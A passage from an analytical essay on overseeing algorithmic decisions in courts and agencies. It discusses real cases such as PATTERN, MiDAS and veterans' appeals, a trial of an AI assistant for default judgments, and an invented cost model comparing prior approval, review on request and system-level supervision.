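The government then reopened far fewer cases than this. When the institute first released its review on 20 January 2021, it promised that the prison service would reassess all 14,170 prisoners. A revised version of the review cut the number to 1,745, the prisoners whose level changed because of the errors in the scoring tables alone. According to a footnote, this was because the Attorney General had not yet approved the provisional version of the tool. That is a reasonable legal point, since officials could hardly apply an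 unauthorised tool. But the other prisoners kept scores from a tool that the department knew had faulty weights.

The institute argued that the errors had not deprived prisoners of any credits, because the pandemic had halted so many programmes. But the prison service had also used PATTERN scores, among other factors, to choose who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic. The review includes no count of prisoners who stayed in prison because of a wrong score.

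Outside reviewers found the errors within a year of the rollout, but the National Institute of Justice took about another year to replace the faulty weights, publishing the corrected version, 1.3, in December 2021. The reviews have continued, and Hester and Labrecque have since worked on the institute's fourth report.

### MiDAS and the accusations of fraud

MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud, was not a judicial algorithm either. It wrongly flagged about 34,000 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015.

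Each of those claimants could know at once that the accusation was false, but not how many others were in the same position. The agency's accounts contained a clue, because Michigan imposes heavy penalties for unemployment fraud. Huq's essay in Psyche reports that the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million, a change that was visible without reviewing individual cases. The rise could have come from false accusations or from the new software catching more fraud, and an agency that earns money from accusations has a weak incentive to find out which.

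Human involvement did not solve the problem. About 44 percent of the fraud findings were still false when staff worked with the system, compared with about 85 percent when the software acted alone during the same period. Staff may have had easier cases, since the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, as far as Huq's account shows. Even if staff did reduce the errors, the remaining error rate makes this weak support for adding a human.

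### Quality reviewers whose work changed nothing

Supervisors who look across thousands of cases can also miss important problems. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits, mostly for disability. Human judges make its decisions, so its quality review programme is a test of system-level checking without the complication of software.

Staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions to look for legal errors. If they found one, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the appeals court reversed or sent back.

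Because the programme selected cases for review at random, researchers could measure the effect of review by comparing reviewed decisions with the rest. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Daniel Ho and three colleagues tracked nearly 600,000 cases. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court should have found fault with fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable difference in either.

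Two of the researchers gave further results in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. The attorneys found defective reasoning at only one-sixth of the rate at which the appeals court found it in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court still reversed or returned three-quarters of them. (This does not mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were faulty, because veterans are more likely to appeal the bad ones.)

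The attorneys' leniency suited the Board because every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate it reported to Congress. That rate stayed between 91 and 95 percent for more than a decade. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, who once ran the review office, recalls in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that he found it hard "to shake the suspicion that our work was not benefiting veterans".

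Other insiders also had doubts. The veterans department's general counsel questioned the accuracy figures in 2010, because the court was sending back so many cases. In 2017 about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board's management. The programme had been running since 1998, but Ho and his colleagues were the first to rigorously test whether it worked.

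Workload probably limited what any review could achieve, because each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, typically with thousands of pages of evidence in each. A judge might repair one draft after reading a memo, but would still have no more time to work on the next.

GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) later found that errors the attorneys identified could easily go uncorrected. The attorneys looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and they could send the judge a memo only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore the memo, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out. One official calculated the accuracy rate reported to the public, nobody checked the calculation, and the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined.

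The appeals court gave the Board a second source of information, which the Board hardly used. Between 2019 and 2022 the court returned more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it, in whole or in part. About three-quarters of the reasons it gave concerned inadequate explanations for the Board's findings. The Board's staff recorded these reasons for most of the period but never fully analysed their causes. Officials objected that the standard for an adequate explanation is subjective, and that the two sides often agree to return a case without any judge examining it. These objections have some merit, since a returned case was not necessarily decided wrongly. Still, the court made the same complaint about thousands of decisions, and the cause was worth investigating.

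The experiment compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, so it could not detect a benefit that reached both groups, such as better training based on the errors the attorneys found. GAO found little support for that possibility, since the Board had no systematic evidence that its training worked.

In June 2024 the Board told GAO that judges must now state in writing whether they accept the attorneys' criticism and are correcting the error. As of October 2024, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open. The Board rejected one of them, a study of how consistently its judges decide, because it feared that pressure for consistency would interfere with their independence. That concern is legitimate if managers use the results to tell judges how to rule, but it is less convincing as a reason not to find out whether two veterans with similar injuries can expect similar decisions.

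### One applicant's count of 254 cases

Sometimes a person contesting one decision reveals a wider pattern. In 2015 Judge Street of Australia's Federal Circuit Court refused an application for review of a migration decision. The applicant appealed, alleging bias, and submitted a sworn statement by the editor of a series of law reports, who claimed that the judge had refused 252 of 254 such applications. The appeal failed, but the Australian media reported the figure widely (Cesta, 2024, *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics*).

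A refusal rate of 99 percent does not prove bias, because most of the applications may have been hopeless. Finding out requires comparing how other judges decided similar cases. A single litigant would struggle to make that comparison, and an appeal court reviewing one decision is not set up to make it.

Outside researchers took over counting the judge's decisions. In 2019 a group at Macquarie University found that he had refused 830 of 844 applications and that appeal courts had overturned 91 of his rulings. The Federal Circuit Court then announced that he was receiving mentoring. In 2022 Ghezelbash and colleagues compared 30 judges and found that his results differed from the median by about 75 percent.

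None of this helped the original applicant or the people who had lost before the same judge and never appealed. Mentoring may improve a judge's later decisions, but it does not reopen earlier ones. The court's response came four years after the applicant's figures, which shows how long a warning can be public before anyone in charge acts on it.

This kind of counting depends on access to judgments and permission to analyse them. In 2019 France made it a crime to reuse judges' identities to analyse their decisions. Legislators worried that such statistics would put pressure on judges and encourage litigants to behave strategically. Crude rankings can mislead, especially if judges hear different kinds of case. But a researcher who published figures like Macquarie's about a French judge could face prosecution, so a similar pattern in France would have to be found another way.

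### Where someone could have seen each fault

The table sorts these faults by where they were visible. It also includes the Johannesburg judgment that cited a case nobody could find, and splits up the MiDAS and Australian episodes because different people could see different parts of them.

| Where the fault was visible | Faults | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| In one file | OxRec's swapped formulas | Anyone who recalculated a score from the published formula |
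| | A false accusation by MiDAS | The accused person |
| | The invented case in Johannesburg | A lawyer who looked up the citation |
| Only across files or in the code | PATTERN's wrong weights | Someone with the developers' code and data |
| | The scale of MiDAS's errors | Someone who checked a sample of accusations |
| | The Australian judge's refusal rate | Someone who counted his rulings and compared them with other judges' |
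| Seen in files but never passed on | Errors in veterans' decisions | The Board's reviewers and the appeals court, which both found them |
| | The Australian rulings that courts overturned | Appeal judges, who corrected them one at a time |

Reviewers can miss a fault in every file even when a single file is enough to reveal it. The father's lawyers in Johannesburg found the invented case because they looked up the citations. Dutch officials handled OxRec scores for seven years, and apparently nobody recalculated one. Another reader for each file would probably not have helped unless that person had been assigned to recalculate the score. A few test cases with known answers would have revealed the swap before the tool scored any defendants.

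PATTERN's errors were harder to find. A supervisor who compared thousands of scores with later arrests would have found that the tool predicted well. To find the errors, the consultants had to compare the code with the developers' description of it, and then with what prison staff were doing. Statistical checks on results therefore cannot replace reading the program, though they can reveal faults that reading the code does not, such as less accurate predictions for one group of people.

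People had already found the faults in the veterans' decisions, so more checking of either kind would have added little. The attorneys wrote memos that judges could ignore, and the Board recorded the court's criticisms without working out what caused them. Passing a finding on is not always enough either. Van Dijck published his concerns about OxRec, and a minister answered questions about them in parliament, but the probation service, which had chosen the tool and relied on it every day, still decided whether to investigate.

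## What does each form of oversight cost, and how much of the time saved is left?

Few courts have measured how long careful checking takes. Some of the best figures come from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff check requests for default judgments, which a court grants when the defendant doesn't respond to a claim. Only 6 percent of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. In the rest, nobody argues the debtor's side, so the staff check is usually the only chance to catch a mistake before judgment.

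Court staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The Stanford study *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined how many mistakes get through by auditing 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had already granted judgment. The claimant in every case was a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. The files averaged about 55 pages.

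Trained law students checked seven requirements in each file, such as whether the debt buyer had sued within four years of the last payment and had documented every sale of the debt. Three students assessed each case separately, and the majority answer counted. They found that 4 percent of the cases had defects that should have barred judgment, that the court should have awarded a lower sum in 10 percent, and that the debt buyer should have amended its papers first in 32 percent. If the 4 percent applied to all 30,000 requests, the court would grant about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse.

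The students took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests a year take about 2,000 hours; at the students' pace, they would take about 7,000. Even at that pace, review might not be as accurate as the audit, which relied on three opinions per case.

### What the AI assistant changed

The Stanford team also built an assistant to help with the check. It converts the file to text, finds the pages relevant to a requirement and has a language model copy out the important passages. It then confirms that those passages appear in the file. The model recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the passages. A human then makes the decision.

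To test the assistant, the team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points (6.0 percent in relative terms) and cut the time by 25.9 percent.

The gains were larger for some requirements. Students with the assistant made 62 percent fewer errors when checking the balance the original lender had written off, and they checked the date of the last payment 34 percent faster. Both tasks involve searching many pages for one fact. The assistant barely reduced errors in the simpler task of comparing the sum requested with the sum in the original complaint.

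The assistant saved students an average of 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. By the same calculation, students with the assistant still spent a little over four minutes on each case, about what the court's attorneys spend now. Experienced attorneys might be faster, but if they checked as carefully as the students did, the assistant would probably improve the court's decisions and save little time.

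On six of the seven requirements, students using the software assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, and on the other they were two points less accurate. These differences could be due to chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

The trial has other limits. The students were new to this work and had a checklist and more time than court staff get. They used the assistant for only one session, so the trial can't show whether they would check less carefully after six months. With the assistant, students caught 82 percent of the defects that should have barred judgment, compared with 73 percent without it, but each group had only 11 such reviews, so the difference is a single case. The trial also used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current language models. Worledge and colleagues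 plan a year-long study at the court.

### An invented court with 100,000 claims

The Los Angeles study measured one kind of individual review. Comparing it with review on request and system-level supervision requires a model. All the numbers in the model below are invented.

A court receives 100,000 small claims a year. Without an algorithm, judges spend 45 minutes on each, or 75,000 hours a year. The court then buys software that decides every claim and gets 4 percent of them wrong, or 4,000 a year.

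Under prior approval, a judge spends 15 minutes on each claim before the decision takes effect, or 25,000 hours in total. The judges catch half of the 4,000 errors, leaving 2,000. They also wrongly change 1 percent of the 96,000 correct results, adding 960 errors for a total of 2,960.

Under review on request, people challenge 20 percent of the wrong results (800 cases) and 4 percent of the right ones (3,840 cases). Each review takes an hour, for a total of 4,640 hours. The reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors they see, or 640, but make about 40 correct results wrong, so about 3,400 errors remain.

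Under system-level supervision, the court spends 5,000 hours a year on testing, audits and repairs. Halfway through the year, the supervisors find and fix a fault that would have caused 2,000 of the year's 4,000 errors. The repair prevents 1,000 errors and leaves 3,000. If the court spends another 1,000 hours reopening the cases the fault already affected, 2,000 errors remain.

| Oversight | Hours spent | Share of the 75,000 hours still saved | Errors left | Hours per error removed |
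|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 4,000 | – |
| Prior approval | 25,000 | 67% | 2,960 | 24 |
| Review on request | 4,640 | 94% | about 3,400 | 8 |
| System-level supervision | 5,000 | 93% | 3,000 | 5 |
| System-level supervision with reopening | 6,000 | 92% | 2,000 | 3 |

Prior approval takes five times as long as system-level supervision without reopening and leaves almost the same number of errors. The remaining errors differ because supervisors remove one recurring fault but leave the scattered mistakes, while judges who check each claim catch some of both.

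The 5,000 hours are a plausible budget for this court. If a panel of three judges re-decided 1,100 cases, enough to compare two groups of litigants, and each judge spent 45 minutes per case, the panel would use about half of those hours. The rest would have to cover testing, repairs and reading the code.

Audits can also take up a large share of the work that automation was supposed to remove. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this with three sets of financial-crime data. Software handled 67 to 84 percent of cases automatically, but staff still reviewed 24 to 46 percent of all cases because they audited some of the automated ones. Too few audits delayed the evidence needed to approve automation, while too many increased the workload.

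The table doesn't include how often judges err without the software. If they get 6 percent of claims wrong, the software makes fewer errors even with no oversight, but if they get 2 percent wrong, only system-level supervision with reopening matches their accuracy.

### When prior approval adds errors

Prior approval reduces the total number of errors in the invented court only because the software makes enough of them. If the software got only 1 percent of claims wrong, the judges would correct 500 of its 1,000 errors but wrongly change 990 of the 99,000 correct results. The court would spend 25,000 hours on approval, and the number of errors would rise from 1,000 to 1,490.

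The break-even point depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of its correct results that they spoil. As a share of all cases, reviewers remove *d* × *e* errors and add *f* × (1 − *e*). Review reduces the total only if it removes more than it adds:

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Rearranged, this becomes:

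*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

With *d* at 50 percent and *f* at 1 percent, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2 percent. The same reviewers therefore improve results when the software's error rate is 4 percent but worsen them when it is 1 percent. As software improves, reviewers have to become more careful about what they change, or their review will eventually make results worse.

The Los Angeles trial provides real values for *d* and *f*. For a hypothetical program that grants every default judgment a debt buyer requests, the error rate is the share of requests with a defect, *d* is the share of defective requests that reviewers reject, and *f* is the share of valid requests that they reject. The break-even points in this table follow from the rates Worledge and colleagues report.

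| Type of defect | Share of reviews with the defect | Break-even point without the assistant | Break-even point with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should bar judgment | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Should reduce the sum | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Needs an amendment | 22% | 26% | 17% |

For defects that should bar judgment, the students made more mistakes than a program that granted every request, which would have been wrong in 11 of 204 cases. Students without the assistant were wrong in about 38, mostly because they rejected valid requests, and students with it were wrong in about 19. The assistant brought the students' mistakes below the program's only for defects that needed an amendment, and roughly level with the program's for defects that affected the sum.

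The court may still have good reason not to grant every request, because someone who loses part of their wages over a debt too old to sue on suffers more than a debt buyer that has to prove its claim again. If a wrongly granted judgment is *w* times as bad as a wrongly refused one, the threshold falls to *f* / (*w* × *d* + *f*). Reviewing the most serious defects is then worthwhile if *w* is more than about 2 with the assistant, or about 4 without it. Many people would accept those ratios, but the court should state the ratio it uses.

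The rule also explains the earlier example of a judge who gets 20 percent of legal questions wrong and always overrules a model that gets 5 percent wrong. That judge corrects 80 percent of the model's errors but replaces 20 percent of its correct answers with wrong ones, so overruling breaks even at a model error rate of 20 percent, far above the model's actual rate.

### Changing the assumptions

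The ranking in the invented court depends on several of its assumptions. The next table shows how many errors each arrangement leaves when one assumption changes at a time. For prior approval, the changes to what reviewers catch or spoil apply only to the judges who check every claim.

| Change | Prior approval | Review on request | System-level supervision | With reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
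| None | 2,960 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Algorithm gets 1% wrong | 1,490 | 880 | 750 | 500 |
| Algorithm gets 10% wrong | 5,900 | 8,440 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Reviewers catch 75% of errors | 1,960 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers spoil 3% of correct results | 4,880 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Half of those wronged ask for review | 2,960 | 2,440 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| The common fault causes only 10% of errors | 2,960 | 3,400 | 3,800 | 3,600 |

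Prior approval leaves the fewest errors if judges catch about three-quarters of the software's mistakes while still wrongly changing only 1 percent of its correct results. The research on bail judges gives little reason to expect this. If judges wrongly change just over 2 percent of correct results, the 25,000 hours bring no benefit.

System-level supervision depends on errors having a common cause and on supervisors finding it. If errors have many unrelated causes, fixing each one barely reduces the total. A supervisor who finds the fault after three months instead of six leaves 2,500 errors, without reopening any cases. One who misses it all year leaves 4,000 and has still spent the 5,000 hours. The faults in OxRec, the Dutch risk tool, went unnoticed for about seven years.

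The number of errors left by review on request depends mostly on how many wronged people complain. If a third did, review on request would leave about as many errors as prior approval and take a fifth of the hours. If only 6 percent did, which is the share of Los Angeles debtors who respond to a claim, it would leave about 3,850 errors.

Supervision takes less time per claim in a large court than in a small one, because an audit needs roughly the same sample in both. Prior approval takes 15 minutes per claim in any court. If supervision always takes 5,000 hours, a court with 10,000 claims would spend 50 hours on it for each error prevented, compared with 24 under prior approval. At about 21,000 claims a year, supervision starts to take less time per error prevented than prior approval. Small courts could share the work of supervision if they all used the same software.

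The 15-minute check is also a guess, and the true figure depends on what the reviewer checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one American state where experienced staff check food-benefit cases before payment. They needed under five minutes per case when they looked only at income, and timing exercises suggested about seven and a half minutes for a broader check.

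Chohlas-Wood then simulated two ways to direct such checks. One used only a statistical score to pick risky cases, and the other also used AI to flag specific discrepancies. In the typical state where both could bring payment errors below a federal threshold, using the score alone cost about seven times as much. Part of that advantage comes from assuming that reviewers would spend five minutes per flag and have an 80 percent chance of correcting a real error, compared with ten minutes and 50 percent for an ordinary check of one part of a case. The combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied these numbers one at a time, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag such errors reliably. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the software.

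### Who asks for review?

The example of the invented court assumes that the 20 percent who challenge a wrong result are a random group. Suppose instead that the 4,000 errors fall equally on richer and poorer litigants, and that 35 percent of the wronged richer litigants ask for review but only 5 percent of the poorer ones do. The average is still 20 percent, but reviewers would correct 560 errors for the richer group and 80 for the poorer group. The process as a whole would then favor richer litigants even if the program treated both groups equally.

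Property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, show a similar pattern. The county uses an algorithm to value homes, and owners can appeal. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, analysed 3.7 million yearly valuations and found that owners appealed 13 percent of them, and that about half of those appeals led to a lower value. The owner of a home valued at about 2.7 times as much as another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to succeed. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less often and were less likely to hire someone to represent them, although those who appealed won somewhat larger reductions.

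This supports Huq's expectation that appeals would favour people with money. But the appeals did less damage than he might have predicted. In Chicago, the county's better model roughly halved the relative overvaluation of cheaper homes, and the improvement was the same whether measured before or after appeals. One likely reason is that appeals lowered values by only about 1.2 percent on average across all the sales studied. Unequal appeals could matter more in court, where a successful challenge may cancel a whole debt.

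In American health insurance, the outcome can depend on whether anyone appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, but 80.7 percent of those appeals overturned the decision. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* puts the success rate for 2025 lower, at 67 percent, and at 47 and 43 percent for two other types of plan.

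As with the veterans' appeals, these rates don't mean that most refusals were wrong. Still, about 3.6 million refusals in 2024 went unchallenged. If appeals would have overturned even one in ten of them, that would be about 360,000 people, nearly as many as appealed and won.

A court would have to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions to learn how many wronged people don't appeal, because counting appeals leaves them out. It could then also see whether these people are mostly poor, old or unable to read the language of the decision letter.

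### Delay and the price of a mistake

Prior approval takes up judges' hours, and it also makes people wait if a court has too few judges. If a full-time judge has 1,600 hours a year for this work, approving 100,000 claims a year requires about 16 judges. A court with 12 could approve only about 77,000, and the rest would join a queue that grew every year. Creditors would wait for their money, and debtors might owe more interest. Chohlas-Wood raises a similar concern about food benefits, where checks before payment could delay help or lead to burdensome requests for documents.

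Review on request avoids that queue, but wrong orders may take effect while people prepare their challenges. With system-level supervision, someone affected by a fault in January may wait until July for a correction, and longer if the court doesn't reopen past cases. A refund with interest may make up for a wrongly collected debt, but a correction can't undo the six months an evicted tenant has spent out of her home.

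The model also counts every error equally. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition (2026)* gives a rule that accounts for the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the review divided by that loss. In the invented court, prior approval lowers the chance from 4 percent to 2.96 percent and takes a quarter of an hour. It is therefore worthwhile only if an error does more harm than 24 hours of a judge's work is worth.

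At an invented rate of 80 euros an hour, prior approval would cost about 1,900 euros for each wrong order it prevents. That would be too much to spend to prevent a wrong order for a 200-euro debt, but well worth it to prevent a wrongful eviction. The calculation leaves out the value of being heard and of having a judge answer for the decision, so it is not enough to decide whether to require review where those are the reasons for it.

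Oversight may also change how people work. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction (2024)* studied tennis, where the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye can correct an umpire's call. It distinguishes the value of review at the umpires' original error rate from its value at their error rate once they know review is possible. A court should make the same distinction. A judge who knows auditors will re-examine some cases may read drafts more carefully, or less carefully because someone else is checking. Either way, a pilot without audits would give a misleading error rate.

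### Can oversight use up the whole saving?

In News Arena's *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), the legal researcher Raisul Islam Sourav argues that automation may not save courts time, because AI needs continuous oversight, auditing and correction. He adds that people who lose trust in automated decisions will appeal more, which would increase the backlog.

In the invented court, oversight alone would take up less than half of the time saved, even if the court used prior approval, review on request and system-level supervision with reopening all at once. Together they would take about 36,000 of the 75,000 hours that the software frees.

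Extra appeals are a more serious threat to the time saved. If distrust led people to challenge 30 percent of all results, reviewing each challenge for one hour would take 30,000 hours. If each challenge needed a hearing and a written ruling that together took two and a half hours, the total would be 75,000 hours and no time would be saved. Courts therefore need to know how often people will object and what happens when they do. In Germany's payment-order procedure, an objection may send the claim to ordinary proceedings, which can take much longer than an hour.

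Sourav's doubt is most convincing where the existing check is already brief. A default judgment in Los Angeles takes four minutes, so software can't save much time, and careful review of its recommendations could use up whatever it saves. The case for the assistant therefore has to be that it prevents bad judgments.

German payment orders are at the other extreme. North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry (JM NRW) counted 1.8 million cases in 2025. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take about 450,000 hours, the work of some 280 full-time staff. Typing in a paper application takes seven minutes, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, so entering 1.8 million by hand would take 210,000 hours, not including any time spent considering whether the debt was owed.

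Estimated time savings don't automatically reduce spending or queues, however. Auditors at ORH criticised the Bavarian payment-order court as overstaffed because it had far more casework staff than in 2004, even though applications had fallen sharply and the software was processing a growing share of them entirely electronically. Since 2023 the justice ministry has cut a net two data-entry posts, and a new data-centre contract saves about 800,000 euros a year. But in June 2026 the auditors noted that the ministry had again given no details about casework staffing. If those staff have spare time, they could check a sample of the orders that nobody now reads.

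## How can the two be combined, and which cases need which?

A court with spare reviewers has to decide which cases to give them. Germany's payment-order program already uses a simple rule, sending cases with unusually large sums or serious inconsistencies to a *Rechtspfleger* and letting the rest through. Other software could send reviewers any case in which its confidence is low.

*Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) proposes a more general method, designed to find mistakes by judges, that a court could also use on rulings by software. The court trains a model on its past decisions to predict how its judges would decide a new case. The model leaves out anything that shouldn't matter, such as which judge got the case, the time of day or whether the judge's football team had just won. Its prediction is therefore roughly the share of the court's judges who would rule for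 the claimant.

Laqueur and Copus call the gap between that prediction and the actual ruling the "degree of error". Suppose the model gives an asylum claim a 95 percent chance of being granted. If the judge refuses it, the gap is 0.95 and the case goes to the top of the list for review, whereas granting it would leave a gap of 0.05 and little reason to look again.

The model only chooses cases for a second look, so a bad prediction doesn't decide a case by itself. The court can also publish the model, because a litigant who games it gets only a review. Since every past case has a ruling, the training data don't have the gap found in bail data, where no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

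The method's main weakness is that it defines an error as a decision that most of the court's judges would think wrong, so a prejudice that most of them share will look normal. Laqueur and Copus also accept that the model will give some obvious errors low scores. An order based on another woman's record may look typical, because nothing in the data shows that the record isn't hers. The method also needs human decisions to train on. If software drafts most rulings, a model trained on them will learn to predict the software's output, including its mistakes, so the court should keep training the model on cases that judges decide without drafts.

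Targeting can save a lot of work when reviewers know what they are looking for. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a tool that scores each person twice, once as they are and once with details such as sex, race and age set to those of the favoured group. If the second score would have turned a rejection into an acceptance, the person counts as harmed. On American census records standing in for job applications, checking the top-ranked 5 percent of decisions found 55 percent of the people harmed, while choosing cases by group membership found 6 percent. The comparison favours the tool because the test that ranks the cases also defines who was harmed. The tool would miss bias that enters through details it does not change, as well as errors unrelated to bias, such as a misread date.

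### Checking the cases that look fine

A court that reviews only suspicious cases never learns about errors that look ordinary. Suppose software decides 20,000 claims a year. Reviewers examine the 1,000 most suspicious and find 300 errors. They then examine 500 chosen at random from the other 19,000 and find 10. That is only 2 percent, but 2 percent of 19,000 is 380, so there are probably more errors among the cases that looked fine than among the suspicious ones. (With a sample of 500, the true number could be anywhere from about 180 to 690.)

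The random sample is an inefficient way to correct individual cases, since reviewers have to read 50 files to find one error. A manager under pressure will want to move reviewers' time to the suspicious files, where they find an error in every third or fourth file. The court should protect the random sample in its published error policy, because without the sample nobody could tell whether the targeting works.

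### Planting errors to see who is awake

Both kinds of check depend on reviewers noticing what is wrong. A court can test this by taking a closed case, changing the names, putting one mistake into the draft and adding the case to a judge's queue. If the judge approves the draft, the system displays a notice that it was a test before anything goes out.

Software testers already work this way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which automated systems searched for security flaws. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The organisers could calculate that the systems missed 14 percent of the planted flaws, but they couldn't calculate a rate for the real ones because nobody knows how many are left.

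Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes checking this by dividing the share of the software's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same checker misses. If judges miss 20 percent of planted errors, but a panel that re-decides cases from the original files finds that they missed 60 percent of the software's own, the ratio is 3. If the software gets 4 percent of 20,000 rulings wrong, an estimate based on the planted errors would be that 160 wrong rulings get past the judges, while the real number is 480.

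A ratio well above 1 means that the checker and the software tend to fail on the same cases. This is a particular danger if the checker is another language model trained on similar text. But Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's answer before forming a view also stops being an independent check. Having judges write down a provisional result first, as Green suggests, should lower the ratio.

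Planted errors could also threaten judicial independence. If a judge catches 18 out of 30, her true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 77 percent, a range too wide to rank her against a colleague. A ministry might rank her anyway, and could then use the score against her if it disliked her rulings. The court should tell judges that tests happen, report results only for the court as a whole, and let each judge see her own results.

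### From one complaint to 240 reopened cases

Reviewers' findings help other litigants only if they reach someone who can fix the software. Suppose a court's software decides small debt claims, and the law gives lenders three years from the borrower's last payment to sue. In September 2026 the software orders a man to pay 900 euros. The lender's statement dates his last payment 10/03/2023, meaning 10 March, so the lender sued about six months too late. The software read the date as 3 October and treated the claim as in time.

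The man objects and points to the date. A judge cancels the order and records on a short form that the software misread a date and which page the date was on. The form goes to the supervisors the same day. It covers what was wrong with the output, not the judge's reasoning, because judges' deliberations are usually confidential. Judges would fill in the same form when they override a draft.

Somebody then has to act on the form. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals recorded why the appeals court returned its cases but hardly used that information. So in this example, whenever a challenge succeeds because of something the software did, the court's supervisors have ten working days to find out whether the same thing happened to anyone else.

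An engineer reruns the man's case and gets the same wrong date. She discovers that an update in May made the software read the month before the day in this lender's statements. The supervisors send all the lender's new claims to a judge until a repaired version has passed its tests. The logs list 6,000 orders for this lender since the update, and when the engineer reruns them with the right dates, 240 of the debts seem too old. The supervisors also check a random sample of other lenders' cases, in case the fault extends beyond this lender.

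The court pauses enforcement of the 240 orders and writes to the debtors, who don't have to apply for anything. Judges reconsider each case, cancelling 210 orders and leaving 30 in place because those borrowers had agreed in writing to give the lender more time. Debtors who have already paid get their money back with interest. The same fault will have led the software to refuse some claims that were filed in time, so the court tells the lender about those too. The engineer adds the man's statement to the tests that every later version must pass.

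At an hour each, reconsidering 240 cases takes 240 hours, compared with 6,000 for all the lender's orders. But the search is possible only if the court has logged which version decided each case and what date it read. The lender could also prevent the search by withdrawing its claim as soon as the man objects, since no challenge would then have succeeded. Withdrawals after an objection should therefore trigger the search too. If none of the 240 debtors objects, the random sample is the court's main chance of finding the fault.

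### An AI that drafts and an arbitrator who signs

Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, already has a design that combines some of these parts. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AI arbitrator began with two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. A single arbitrator typically handles these small disputes for a fixed fee, according to Evenchik, Brauer and Martin's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* (2025).

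The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process that both parties must opt into. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the AI summarises them for that party to correct. The AI then writes up the case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment. A human arbitrator edits the AI's statement of the key issues and responds to its analysis of them. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

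The association also supervises the system as a whole. It trained the AI on its own past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, started with one narrow type of case, and has a committee that oversees the model's outputs. It now uses the tool for commercial disputes too.

Letting the parties correct the summaries is the best part of the design. A builder who sent an invoice is much more likely than a judge to notice that a summary has left it out. The design is weaker at the end. The parties see neither the AI's analysis nor its draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in the reasoning before the award is final. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes her responsible for finding and correcting such mistakes, but no published step has her reach a view before she reads the AI's.

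The association says cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less. It had already given similar figures in October 2025, based on tests before the launch. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, so the savings in real disputes are uncertain. To judge the oversight, one would also need to know how often arbitrators change a draft and how many planted errors they catch.

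### An award that a court blamed on AI

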